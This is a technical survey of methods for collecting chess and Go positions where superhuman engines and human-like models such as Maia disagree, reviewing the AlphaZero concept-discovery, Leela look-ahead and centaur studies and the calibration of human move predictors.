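# Building large datasets of positions where superhuman game engines and human-like models disagree

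## What a disagreement position is and why researchers collect them

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by evaluating positions and searching ahead, and the best engines have outplayed every human for about two decades. Researchers have built human-like models, which predict the move a person of a given rating would play, good or bad. In a disagreement position, the human-like model gives little probability to the engine's preferred move, and the choice of move affects the result. Researchers want large collections of these positions because some may show things about the game that strong programs have learned and people have not. Most of the evidence comes from chess, with some from Go.

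One example involves AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a position in which White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. They write that most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, a quiet queen move to White's own back rank, to regroup the pieces on the other side. The move takes pressure off the black king and the slow plan gives Black time to prepare, but according to the study it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

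The researchers used their own judgement to say that most chess players would take on h5. A human-like model can instead estimate the probability that players would choose a move, and can do so for millions of positions.

### What the two models output

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability before any search. The value estimates the expected result; Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, gives it on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The search then explores continuations, using the policy to select moves and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. It visits promising moves more often, and each move's share of the visits serves as a revised probability. The engine's final choice can therefore differ from the move with the highest policy probability.

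Unlike some other engines, Stockfish 18 has no policy output. It evaluates millions of positions per second with a neural network and picks the move whose continuation scores best. Press and Golubev (2026) identify it as the strongest engine at the time they wrote *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*.

A node is one position examined during a search. Node counts measure effort independently of hardware, although a node in Leela takes far more computation than a node in Stockfish. By default, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives Leela only 400 nodes per position, which is enough for superhuman play. Depth is the number of single moves, or plies, that a search nominally looks ahead, so a depth of 20 means ten moves by each side. The figure is nominal because engines cut some lines short and extend others. An engine returns its chosen move along with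 a principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. After Qc1, it would show where White's pieces are heading and how Black tries to stop them.

Engines such as Stockfish evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An extra pawn matters a great deal in a level game but hardly at all to a player who is already a queen ahead, so researchers often convert centipawns to a win probability. This is the expected result on a scale from 0 to 100%, with a draw counting as half a win. Press and Golubev note that an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns converts to roughly 57 to 61% under the formula used by the chess site Lichess.

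Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. Equal ratings predict 50%, and a 200-point lead predicts about 76%. Lichess uses a system derived from Elo with its own pool of players, so a Lichess rating of 1500 is not quite equivalent to a tournament rating of 1500.

For positions with very few pieces, a precomputed table called a tablebase gives the exact result under perfect play, so nobody needs an estimate.

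The human-like model has a simpler output. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, put its question as "What move will a human at this skill level play?" Their model, Maia, is a network of AlphaZero's type trained on human games from Lichess, and it makes its prediction from the policy alone, without search. Its successors take the players' ratings as an input: Maia-2, and then Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) introduced. The same board thus yields one distribution of moves for a novice and another for an expert. For the Qc1 position, a model set to a high rating might give 55% to Rxh5 and 2% to Qc1, with the rest spread over other moves. (These figures are invented, but the output has this form.)

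### What the collections are for

Schut and colleagues picture chess knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what machines know. The overlap is substantial. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, even though the program had never seen a human game. In a position picked at random, an engine will therefore tend to do something that good players already understand. Researchers collect disagreement positions to find the part of M that lies outside H.

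The best-known candidate for that region comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that its team estimated a human would have a one in 10,000 chance of playing, as Press and Golubev recount. A human-like model estimates this probability for every legal move in every position. The estimate alone only identifies rare moves, most of which are bad. If an engine confirms that a rare move is also the best one, the position becomes a candidate for machine knowledge.

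There is some evidence that people can learn from such candidates. Schut and colleagues gave chess puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then gave them new puzzles built on the same concepts. Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards, and each of them improved. However, the group was tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

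A similar contrast between strong and weak play also seems to correlate with which moves players admire. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) trained a classifier on annotations from Lichess users. With the stronger engine's rating of a move held constant, the classifier predicted that the move would seem more brilliant when a weaker engine rated it lower. This finding is about taste, and a move that looks brilliant may teach an expert nothing new.

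### Three reasons for a disagreement

A disagreement can arise because the engine has knowledge that people lack, because it calculates further than they do, or because one of the two models is wrong. Researchers can rarely tell which from a single position.

Another puzzle from the grandmaster study shows what machine knowledge might look like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move on general principles. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king, and then retreats the bishop to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the researchers thought that using it here to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice was potentially novel.

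But the same puzzle could be an example of calculation. The sacrifice works because of one detail at the end of a specific sequence of moves, and an engine that examines enough sequences will find the sacrifice without using any general idea. Schut and colleagues list computing power, new knowledge, and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as separate sources of superhuman play, and they set out to study only the last two. If computing power alone explains a move, a person may learn nothing from it that they can use in another game.

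Some measurements help separate what an engine calculates from what it has learned. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) scores how counter-intuitive a puzzle is by how much the best move's win rate changes between a shallow and a deep Stockfish search, and how much the move's probability changes between AlphaZero's policy and the end of AlphaZero's search. A move that looks poor until the search goes deep is probably strong because of calculation. A move that the policy favours from the start reflects something the network learned in training. However, a network can also learn to do some calculating of its own. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines how Leela's network represents later moves in lines of three, five and seven moves. A network's policy can therefore include some look-ahead even before search, so these measurements cannot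 fully separate what a network knows from what it works out.

A more ordinary problem is error in the human-like models. In the main comparison in *Otter* (2026), Maia-2's top prediction matched the human move 53.25% of the time, and the newer Otter model's matched 55.23%. Some misses occur because two players with the same rating often choose differently in the same position, but others must be model errors. A search for extreme disagreements will tend to select the positions where the model most underestimates people.

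Engines also make mistakes, and no stronger player exists to correct them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* therefore tests whether an engine's evaluations are consistent with each other. An engine should give the same evaluation to a position and its mirror image, and to a position before and after the engine's recommended move, after adjusting for the change of side. Any large difference shows that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. The tests covered 400,000 positions from a database of games.

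Disagreements are a little harder to interpret because engines and people have different aims. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally. People play against opponents who get tired and run short of time, so a player may see the engine's move and sensibly choose another.

### The stages of the pipeline

The pipeline exists to isolate the disagreements that rest on knowledge. Its stages run in this order:

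1. The builder chooses an engine and a human-like model, and fixes the rating for which the human-like model will predict moves.
2. The builder gathers a large stock of positions, usually from recorded games.
3. Both models process every position, the engine with a small search budget.
4. A measure of disagreement gives each position a score, and thresholds on that score determine which positions stay.
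5. The engine searches the remaining positions again, much more deeply, and the builder drops those where its preference does not hold up.
6. Filters remove positions that carry no useful information, such as duplicates and positions with only one legal move.

Much of this order is meant to limit computation. The total grows with the number of positions and the nodes searched for each, so it makes sense to run the quick tests on every position and the deep search only on the few that pass.

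The deeper search is good at catching engine errors but much less effective at removing merely calculated moves. It may even make that problem worse, since a move that survives a very deep search may be one that only a very deep search could justify. This is the main reason these moves are so hard to remove.

Nobody appears to have published a large dataset built with this exact pipeline; repeated searches of the preprint literature found none. Several projects come close. The largest, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), collects more than one million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the engine's best move at higher ones. It counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the win probability by more than 10 percentage points. The dataset is large enough, but its selection rule is nearly the opposite of the one needed. Maia-2 predicts that a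 strong amateur will solve every position in the set, so the set excludes any position that defeats the model's strongest setting.

A human-like model can give a move almost no probability even when it contains much of the information needed to find it. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Maia-2, its accuracy at finding the best move in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the unchanged earlier layers evidently held much of what the model needed to find those moves. The model's output is therefore more a forecast of behaviour than a measure of what anyone understands.

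Other work has paired an engine with a human-like model for a different purpose. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (2026) used Stockfish 14 as a strong reference and a Maia model aimed at players rated 1100 as a weak one, both limited to a one-ply search, to evaluate tactics that its own program had generated. The evaluation covered 325,830 positions from 5,000 Lichess games. Schut and colleagues did select positions where models disagreed, but they compared two versions of AlphaZero. They used human games only later, to check whether the resulting concepts were new.

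## How three published studies selected their positions

Three chess studies have collected positions where two models disagree. Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero with a slightly weaker version of itself, another study compared Leela with a very small neural network, and the third compared Leela with Maia. None of them aimed to build the kind of dataset described above, but each gives enough detail to trace the whole selection process and to see what its disagreements can mean.

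### AlphaZero against an earlier version of itself

The researchers used a late AlphaZero checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) that was 75 Elo points weaker than the final network. This difference is small, and the checkpoint would still be expected to score about 39% against the final network.

The study kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the policies of the two versions had different top moves. The comparison did not use search.

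The rule does not depend on how strongly either version favors its move. A position would qualify if the final network gave 41% to one move and 40% to another, and the checkpoint gave the reverse. The study also mentions no minimum gap in value between the two moves, so in some of the positions the choice between them probably hardly affects the result.

For Schut and colleagues these positions were only raw material. They wanted concepts, which they define as units of knowledge and represent as vectors in the network's internal activations. AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play from each position, along with other lines that it rates lower. The researchers looked for a vector v that separates the two:

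minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activations after t moves of an inferior one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present along the line AlphaZero chose as along the line it rejected. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping it small forces most of them to zero, which should leave a vector that describes one idea rather than a mixture. (A vector of all zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so the actual calculation presumably requires some margin.) For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts can be left out, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

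This produces many vectors, but most are useless because they represent ideas that people already have or fit only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept was teachable, using a much earlier checkpoint as a student. They picked the latest checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's top move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They report that requiring teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts.

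The researchers then trained the student to match AlphaZero's policy on some of the illustrative positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept's positions improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of ordinary self-play training.

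The next step, the test for novelty, was the first to use human games. The researchers ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. From each group they calculated a set of basis vectors, which are directions that can be combined to reproduce the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept from each set separately. The novelty score is the error when using k vectors from the human games minus the error when using k vectors from AlphaZero's games. A concept passed if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. The test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability test, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both.

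The novelty test is reasonable, but it measures human knowledge indirectly. It relies on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so an idea that the network encodes poorly would barely show up in the results. The games also show only part of what grandmasters know. And the overall difference between the two groups of games was modest. In one late layer of the network, the activations from human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. In two of the other layers the researchers examined, the two groups barely differed.

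Each position the grandmasters saw had to illustrate one of the surviving concepts. To test a position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search on it and checked that, at every step, the concept was at least as present along the preferred line as along an inferior one. They had used the same condition to find the vector. AlphaZero's search determines which line is preferred, so if it overrates an attack, a puzzle may pass that mistake on to the grandmasters.

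### The grandmaster test

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and about as many new ones afterwards. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or gave them any explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Schut and colleagues report these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing the solutions | After seeing the solutions |
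|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last row has a small inconsistency. The study reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which fits a final score of 7 out of 16 (44%), not 7 out of 15. The study also reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this total appears to count the first batch twice, because the players saw it again with the solutions. The scores are based on 24 attempts each for three players and 31 for the fourth.

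Almost half of the overall gain came from the first grandmaster, who solved none of the 12 initial puzzles and so could not do worse. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If the 13 concepts are treated as independent, the standard error must be at least about 0.32 given these counts. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported error. This is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than it first appears.

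A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The researchers split the puzzles between the two scored phases at random, so nobody could save the easy ones for the end, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, the difficulty could still differ a lot by chance. The random split also doesn't rule out that the players had only learned to look for strange moves. To test that, some grandmasters would have needed to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers did run this control on the student network, by training it on random positions. They may have felt they had too few world champions to use any for a comparison.

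It is also unclear what a player would learn from one of these concepts. The puzzle in which White provokes a pawn to h6 before sacrificing the queen shares a concept with another in which AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move and later gives up the pawn in front of its own king to open the position. Both plans begin by improving a piece's placement and lead to an unusual sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues admit that the exact connection is not obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. The researchers say that statistical conclusions would require more participants.

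### Leela against a much smaller network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Leela's policy network internally looks ahead to future moves, even when no search is running. Many positions would be useless for this because a network can often find a good move from general patterns, so the researchers wanted positions where those patterns would probably fail.

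They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess generated automatically from human games using computer analysis. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the solver's advantage, and the solution is at least three plies long: a move by the solver, a reply by the opponent, and another move by the solver.

Their weaker model was Little Demon 2, a version of Leela with only 390,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. The Leela network they were studying has 109 million, or about 280 times as many. They ran both without search and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

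- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% to each of the solver's moves.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of the solver's moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

The 10% limit selects difficult puzzles. The requirement on Leela ensures that the network finds the solution, since there would be little point in looking inside it for the right continuation if it would play something else. The condition on the opponent's reply keeps the line predictable. If Black had three sensible replies, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, and nobody could expect the network to have determined it in advance.

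These rules left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Most of the others were removed because they were too easy for Little Demon 2. A puzzle can count as too easy even when the model gives a wrong move the highest probability, since a 15% probability on the right move is enough to fail the 10% test. The limit also applies to every move the solver makes, so a puzzle that opens with a brilliant sacrifice is excluded if it ends with an obvious capture. Someone collecting surprising moves would probably want to keep that puzzle and apply the limit only to the first move.

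The study takes its correct answers from Lichess solutions rather than from either network, which is an important advantage over simply comparing the two. Leela's policy is strong but not superhuman. A Lichess bot using a slightly smaller policy network has reached ratings above 2600, which Jenner and colleagues place clearly below the best human players. If they had kept every position where Leela confidently disagreed with Little Demon 2, they would also have collected some of Leela's mistakes. Using the Lichess solutions excludes these mistakes to the extent that the computer analysis behind the solutions is correct.

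Lichess also gives every puzzle a difficulty rating based on how people do when they try to solve it. The researchers chose not to use these ratings because they wanted puzzles that were hard for neural networks, free of human idiosyncrasies, and selected by a method that would work where no human ratings exist. A study of machine knowledge that people lack would have reason to use the ratings, because human idiosyncrasies are what it is trying to capture.

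Jenner and colleagues report that they chose their cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles by hand and picking a procedure that seemed to produce interesting ones. They did not adjust it after seeing their experimental results, so they did not tune the selection to get the answer they hoped for. But nobody knows whether 5% or 20% would have worked better than 10%, or what share of the 22,500 puzzles require looking ahead. Sacrifices are also much more common in the selected puzzles than in the original set.

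The researchers then used the weak network a second time, to choose an altered version of each position. They tried hundreds of small changes, such as adding, removing or moving a piece or pawn, to find one that ruined the solution but that only the stronger network would detect. They kept a change only if it lowered Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% while hardly reducing Little Demon 2's probability for that move. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these tend to replace the best move with a stronger one. Of the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered Little Demon 2's policy the least.

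The result is a pair of nearly identical positions whose best moves differ for a reason that the weak network misses. Jenner and colleagues used the pairs to trace where Leela stores information. They copied some of its activations from the altered position into its processing of the original and measured how much the final move probabilities changed. The square where the solver's second move would land was unusually important. In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted that second move from the network's activations 92% of the time.

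Pairs like these could also be useful in a collection of disagreement positions, because a single position shows that the engine chooses an unexpected move but gives little indication of why. The queen sacrifice in the AlphaZero puzzle was much easier to understand once the researchers pointed out that it loses without the pawn on h6. A search for small changes could find such details automatically. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tried this with a human-like model in place of the small network.

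### Maia against Leela

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments was open to people, computer programs, and human-machine teams known as centaurs. The centaurs consistently finished first, even though the programs were already stronger than any person. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated such a team to find out how this could happen. It used a Maia model rated 1900 as the human and a Leela network trained only through self-play as the machine. Both played without search.

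Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish. The team played any move they both preferred, and a "manager" chose between their two moves when they disagreed. The researchers tried several kinds of manager, including a strong chess engine and a network trained on the results of the team's games.

They also wanted to check that Maia still played like a person as part of a team. When a team keeps switching between two players, it can reach positions unlike those in the human games Maia was trained on. So they ran games in which the manager chose between the two players at random, and collected 10,000 pairs of moves by recording each model's recommendation whenever the two disagreed.

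The researchers took their list of human habits from a book on the good moves that players tend to overlook. According to the book, people are drawn to aggressive moves, follow the rules that chess clubs teach, and look forwards and towards the centre more readily than backwards or towards the edges. Shoresh and Loewenstein found most of these tendencies in Maia:

- Maia recommended captures and checks more often than Leela did.
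- Maia castled more often, and more often moved knights, bishops and queens.
- Leela made more flank moves, meaning moves that start and finish within the three files nearest one side of the board.
- Maia showed no reluctance to move pieces backwards compared with Leela.

This fits the difference between the natural capture Rxh5 and AlphaZero's quiet Qc1 fairly well.

The result for backward moves is harder to interpret. People may be less reluctant to retreat than the book suggests, or Leela may avoid retreats as much as people do. Maia may also have failed to learn a real human blind spot. It would then give too much probability to retreats that people overlook, and a pipeline built on Maia would miss some of the positions it was meant to find. The study compared Maia with Leela and did not test any people, so it cannot show which explanation is right. A similar overall rate of captures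 and checks also does not show that Maia would predict the right capture in a particular position.

A difference in style also doesn't show which model's move is better. The study's main experiment used a Leela network about as strong as Maia, so a disagreement between them is no reason to trust Leela over Maia. Against a weak setting of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, Maia scored 40% on its own and Leela scored 35%.

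Shoresh and Loewenstein built an "oracle" manager that could simulate both Maia's and Leela's moves to the end of the game, knowing exactly how Stockfish would reply. With the oracle choosing, the team scored 80%, twice Maia's score alone. The oracle rarely chose Leela's move, and they conclude that a small number of decisions accounted for much of the gain. Even with a stronger Leela network, the oracle still found positions where Maia's move led to a better result. The oracle's choices don't show which move is best in general, though, because it was choosing for one team against one predictable opponent.

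The strong engine, Stockfish searching to a depth of 15, did much worse as manager. It would have scored 94% against the same opponent playing its own moves, but when it could only choose between Maia's move and Leela's, the team scored only 50%. Having just two options is only part of the reason, since the oracle had the same two. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine judged each move as if a player of its own strength would continue the game, when Maia and Leela had to. The best move on the board can be a poor choice for a player who will not find the follow-up. This is also true of people, and is one reason a person might learn little from a correct engine move shown without its continuation.

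The researchers found no simple feature of a position that clearly showed which model to trust. They compared 15 measurements, including the number of pieces left, the pawn structure and the freedom of each king, between positions where their trained manager preferred one model and positions where it preferred the other. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 is the maximum, the largest effect was 0.61. A simple linear model using these features chose the same player every time. The features helped when a deep neural network combined them, but its choices were hard to explain.

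### What each weaker model stands for

The AlphaZero checkpoint is a snapshot of one stage in AlphaZero's training. McGrath and colleagues found that the network started with none of the human concepts they looked for and acquired many of them during training. It need not acquire them in the order that people do, so an earlier checkpoint may lack something that every club player knows. A position that depends on that knowledge would then look like a discovery.

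The opposite error, leaving out a position that belongs in the collection, is just as likely. A version only 75 Elo points below AlphaZero is presumably still far stronger than any person. If AlphaZero learned an idea early in training that people have never noticed, both versions will use it and choose the same move, so the position will not be collected. Schut and colleagues could later remove some of the familiar ideas with their novelty test, but they had no way to recover positions that the first comparison had missed.

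Little Demon 2 is a very small network, and its limits can be quite unlike human ones, as one of the study's puzzles shows. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Under the study's rules, Little Demon 2 must have assigned a probability of no more than 10% to both the knight move and the checkmate. Some people would miss the knight sacrifice, but very few club players would miss the checkmate once the pawn had captured.

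Only Maia models human play, and it does so imperfectly. It predicts a little over half of people's moves, and the version in the centaur study represents strong amateurs. A grandmaster might immediately find a move to which Maia at 1900 gives almost no probability. Maia is therefore good for judging what an ordinary tournament player would learn from a position, but it can't reliably show whether any human already knows it.

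The three methods could be combined fairly easily. Someone building a dataset could use Jenner and colleagues' rule with Maia in place of Little Demon 2 and an engine with search in place of Leela's policy. The 10% limit might not suit the new models, because Jenner and colleagues chose it by eye for a different network. A limit that selects difficult puzzles when used with Little Demon 2 may select something else when used with a model that predicts human moves.

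## Models that predict human moves

Whether a position enters the collection depends on the probability the human-like model assigns to the engine's move. A position probably qualifies at 3% and does not at 30%. Small probabilities are hard to estimate accurately, and the main results reported for these models mostly concern the moves they rank highest.

### How a human-like model learns

Each training example consists of a position from a human game, the players' ratings, and the move the player actually made. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the log loss:

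log loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(mᵢ | sᵢ, rᵢ)

Here p is the model's probability, sᵢ the position, rᵢ the ratings, mᵢ the move played, and N the number of examples. The loss on an example is 0.69 if the model gave the played move a probability of 50%, and 3.9 if it gave 2%. The loss doesn't depend on how good the move was. If 70% of players at some rating capture on h5 in a given position, the average loss for that position is lowest when the model gives the capture 70%. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies, but few positions recur after the opening, so the network has to generalise from similar ones.

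Maia predicts human moves more accurately without search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it a search of only ten rollouts, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search presumably shifts probability towards moves that work and away from the mistakes people often make.

### From Maia to Maia-3 and Otter

The original Maia was nine separate networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each was trained on 12 million games and was most accurate for players rated near its own band, with peak accuracies of about 51 to 53%. In the same test, the best Leela network matched 46% of human moves and the best Stockfish setting matched 41%. Stockfish's deepest setting predicted even weak players' moves better than most of its shallow settings did, so weakening the engine did not make it play more like a human. Dataset builders therefore need a model trained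 on human games to predict what people will play.

Separate networks for different ratings can contradict each other. For example, one may predict that 1400-rated players find a move, while the next predicts that 1500-rated players miss it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes only the current position and both players' ratings as inputs. The network learned from 169 million rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 15 minutes per player.

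Maia-3 followed in 2026, trained on faster blitz games. *Chessformer* reports that the largest version of Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Maia-3 also takes in the seven previous positions, because recent moves help predict the next one. Otter, from the same year, takes in the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. *Otter* reports that a version with neither input matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the move history raised this to 52.85%, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4 percentage points. History may help a better network less, since it improved a small version of Maia-3 only from 54.0% to 55.4%.

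KataGo, an open-source Go engine, comes with a second network that predicts human moves. The network takes the player's rank as an input for amateurs and the year for professionals. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used it as the human prior, the estimate of human play before any search. The network matched 52 to 54% of moves by strong amateurs, and 52.1% of moves by professionals in 2014–15 and 55.5% in 2025.

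Carlson worked mainly on chess. His model, Matilda, takes the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities, adds an engine's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust those probabilities to fit the moves people played.

| Model | Rating or skill setting | Input besides position and skill | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Nine networks, 1100 to 1900 | Last 12 plies | Up to 52.9% |
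| Maia-2 (2024) | Bands, the highest for everyone above 2000 | None | 53.25% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Continuous scale, training bands up to 2600 | Previous seven positions | 57.1% |
| Otter (2026) | Bands, the highest for everyone from 2000 up | Last 20 moves and the clock | 55.23% |
| KataGo human network (2024) | Amateur rank or professional era | Not covered here | 52.1 to 55.5% |

The figures in the last column come from different tests. Maia-3's comes from blitz games without their opening moves, while Otter's comes from rapid games that include openings, the phase it predicted worst. The table therefore doesn't show that Maia-3 is better than Otter. The evidence that Maia-3 beats Maia-2 is stronger, because Carlson also compared those two on rapid games. For players rated 1500 to 1800, Maia-2 matched 51.3% of moves and the largest Maia-3 matched 55.1%.

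The builder can choose whether to give Maia-3 the game history. With the history, Maia-3 can make different predictions for the same position if players reached it by different routes. A dataset of positions arguably needs the more general prediction, made without the history. Maia-3 can work without it because its developers hid some of the history in 5% of the training examples. With Otter, the builder would also have to choose a clock reading. A nearly full clock makes most sense, because people may miss a move with ten seconds left that they would easily find with five minutes.

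### Why 57% is not a failing grade

Tang and colleagues point out that even one player won't always choose the same move in the same position, let alone two players with the same rating. This limits a model's accuracy. Even if a model predicted exactly how often players choose each move, its best single guess would be the most popular move, which would be right only as often as players chose it. If players choose the most popular move 57% of the time on average, the model's accuracy would be 57%.

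The upper limit on how accurately a model can predict human moves is unknown. The Maia-3 researchers suspect that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players, whose moves are simple but erratic. They think strong players are more consistent and harder to model, which leaves more room for improvement. Carlson's figures support this. Among players rated 900 to 1200, the 79-million-parameter version of Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves and the 23-million version matched 51.9%. Among players rated 2500 to 2800, the larger version matched 61.2% and the smaller 58.8%. Anyone building a dataset at high ratings therefore has good reason to use the larger network.

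Accuracy also depends only on which move a model ranks first. If two models both rank Rxh5 first, but one gives Qc1 a probability of 2% and the other gives it 15%, their accuracy on this position is the same. However, a 10% limit on Qc1's probability would keep the position under one model and reject it under the other.

Perplexity uses more of the predicted distribution than accuracy does. It is the exponential of the log loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if four moves were equally likely. Maia-2 scored 4.07, and the best of the original Maia networks scored 4.67. Perplexity is still an average over all positions, so it can hide a fault that affects only unlikely moves.

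Strong players sometimes play moves that Maia-3 ranks low. In Carlson's test of about 1.56 million moves by players rated above 2500, Maia-3 ranked the move played first 62% of the time and second 18% of the time. It ranked about one move in 21 sixth or lower. An engine move that Maia-3 ranks seventh is therefore unpopular, but strong players may still find it.

### Testing calibration where it matters

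A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often players choose the moves. For example, players should choose about 3% of the moves to which it gives a 3% probability. The pipeline uses low probabilities, so the builder should test calibration in that range.

To test calibration, the builder runs the model over games that it did not see in training, collects every legal move that it gave a probability between 2% and 5%, and counts how many of those moves players chose. If the model is calibrated and 100,000 such moves have an average probability of 3%, players should have chosen about 3,000 of them, give or take a hundred or so. If they chose 4,500, the model underestimates these moves by a third, and a nominal limit of 3% admits moves that people play 4.5% of the time.

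A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the unlikely moves that end up in the dataset. Most moves in the 2 to 5% range are mediocre, but the pipeline keeps only the ones that the engine prefers. People try to find good moves, so they may choose the engine's move more often than other moves with the same predicted probability. The builder should therefore repeat the count for each rating band, using only moves that the engine ranks first. This takes some engine time, but it tests the model on the kind of moves that the dataset contains.

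*Otter* takes the model's high top-five accuracy as a sign of better calibration. Players chose one of its five most likely moves 90.95% of the time, but this is weak evidence that its probabilities are accurate. A model could give those five moves a combined probability of 99% or 70% and get the same score. A quick partial check would be to add up the probability Otter gives to all the other moves in each position, which should average about 9% if the model is calibrated.

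### Known errors and what they do to the dataset

*Otter* reports that its model systematically under-predicts blunders, but gives no figures. If this is true of the model's move probabilities, Otter assigns too much probability to sensible moves, often including the engine's choice. A dataset builder using Otter would then miss some positions that people get wrong and underestimate the expected loss in many others.

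Models' apparent weakness at predicting blunders may come partly from measuring accuracy by their top-ranked move. Suppose 20% of players blunder in some position, but in four different ways, with 5% choosing each. A perfect model would give the four blunders 20% in total but would never rank one first, because each is less popular than the normal move. *Otter* attributes the weakness to rare mistakes carrying little weight in training, but log loss is lowest when a model predicts the true frequencies of rare moves as well as common ones. The original Maia and Maia-2 also predict bad moves less accurately than good ones, which could happen even if their probabilities were perfect. Settling the question would require a calibration test that compares the probabilities models give to blunders with how often people play them.

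A model without search can also fail to predict moves that people find by calculating. A player may be drawn to a capture, see that it loses a piece two moves later, and play the engine's move instead. If the model has learned that such captures attract players, but not that players often calculate and reject them, it assigns too little probability to the engine's move, and the dataset builder keeps a position that people handle well.

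Carlson's results suggest that this happens with very strong players. In games by players rated above 2800, he found 2,559 positions where Maia-3's first choice was at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate according to Stockfish. These are close to being disagreement positions, but the players found Stockfish's first choice in 886 of them (35%). A dataset that used these positions as examples of what elite players don't know would have been wrong about a third of the time.

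To see what search adds, he trained two versions of his model on the same data, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. The positions just described made up 5% of the test but accounted for about 32% of the total improvement in log loss, after subtracting the cases where the evaluations made the prediction worse. Part of the improvement may come from the engine making up for the small number of players at this level that Maia-3 learned from. In Go, where the human network has settings for professionals, the improvement was only about 2% for professionals and close to zero for amateurs.

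It is less clear how much calculation matters for players rated below 2800. Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but most of those moves came from blitz games, for which Carlson ran no engine search, so this result is weak evidence of how much search would have added.

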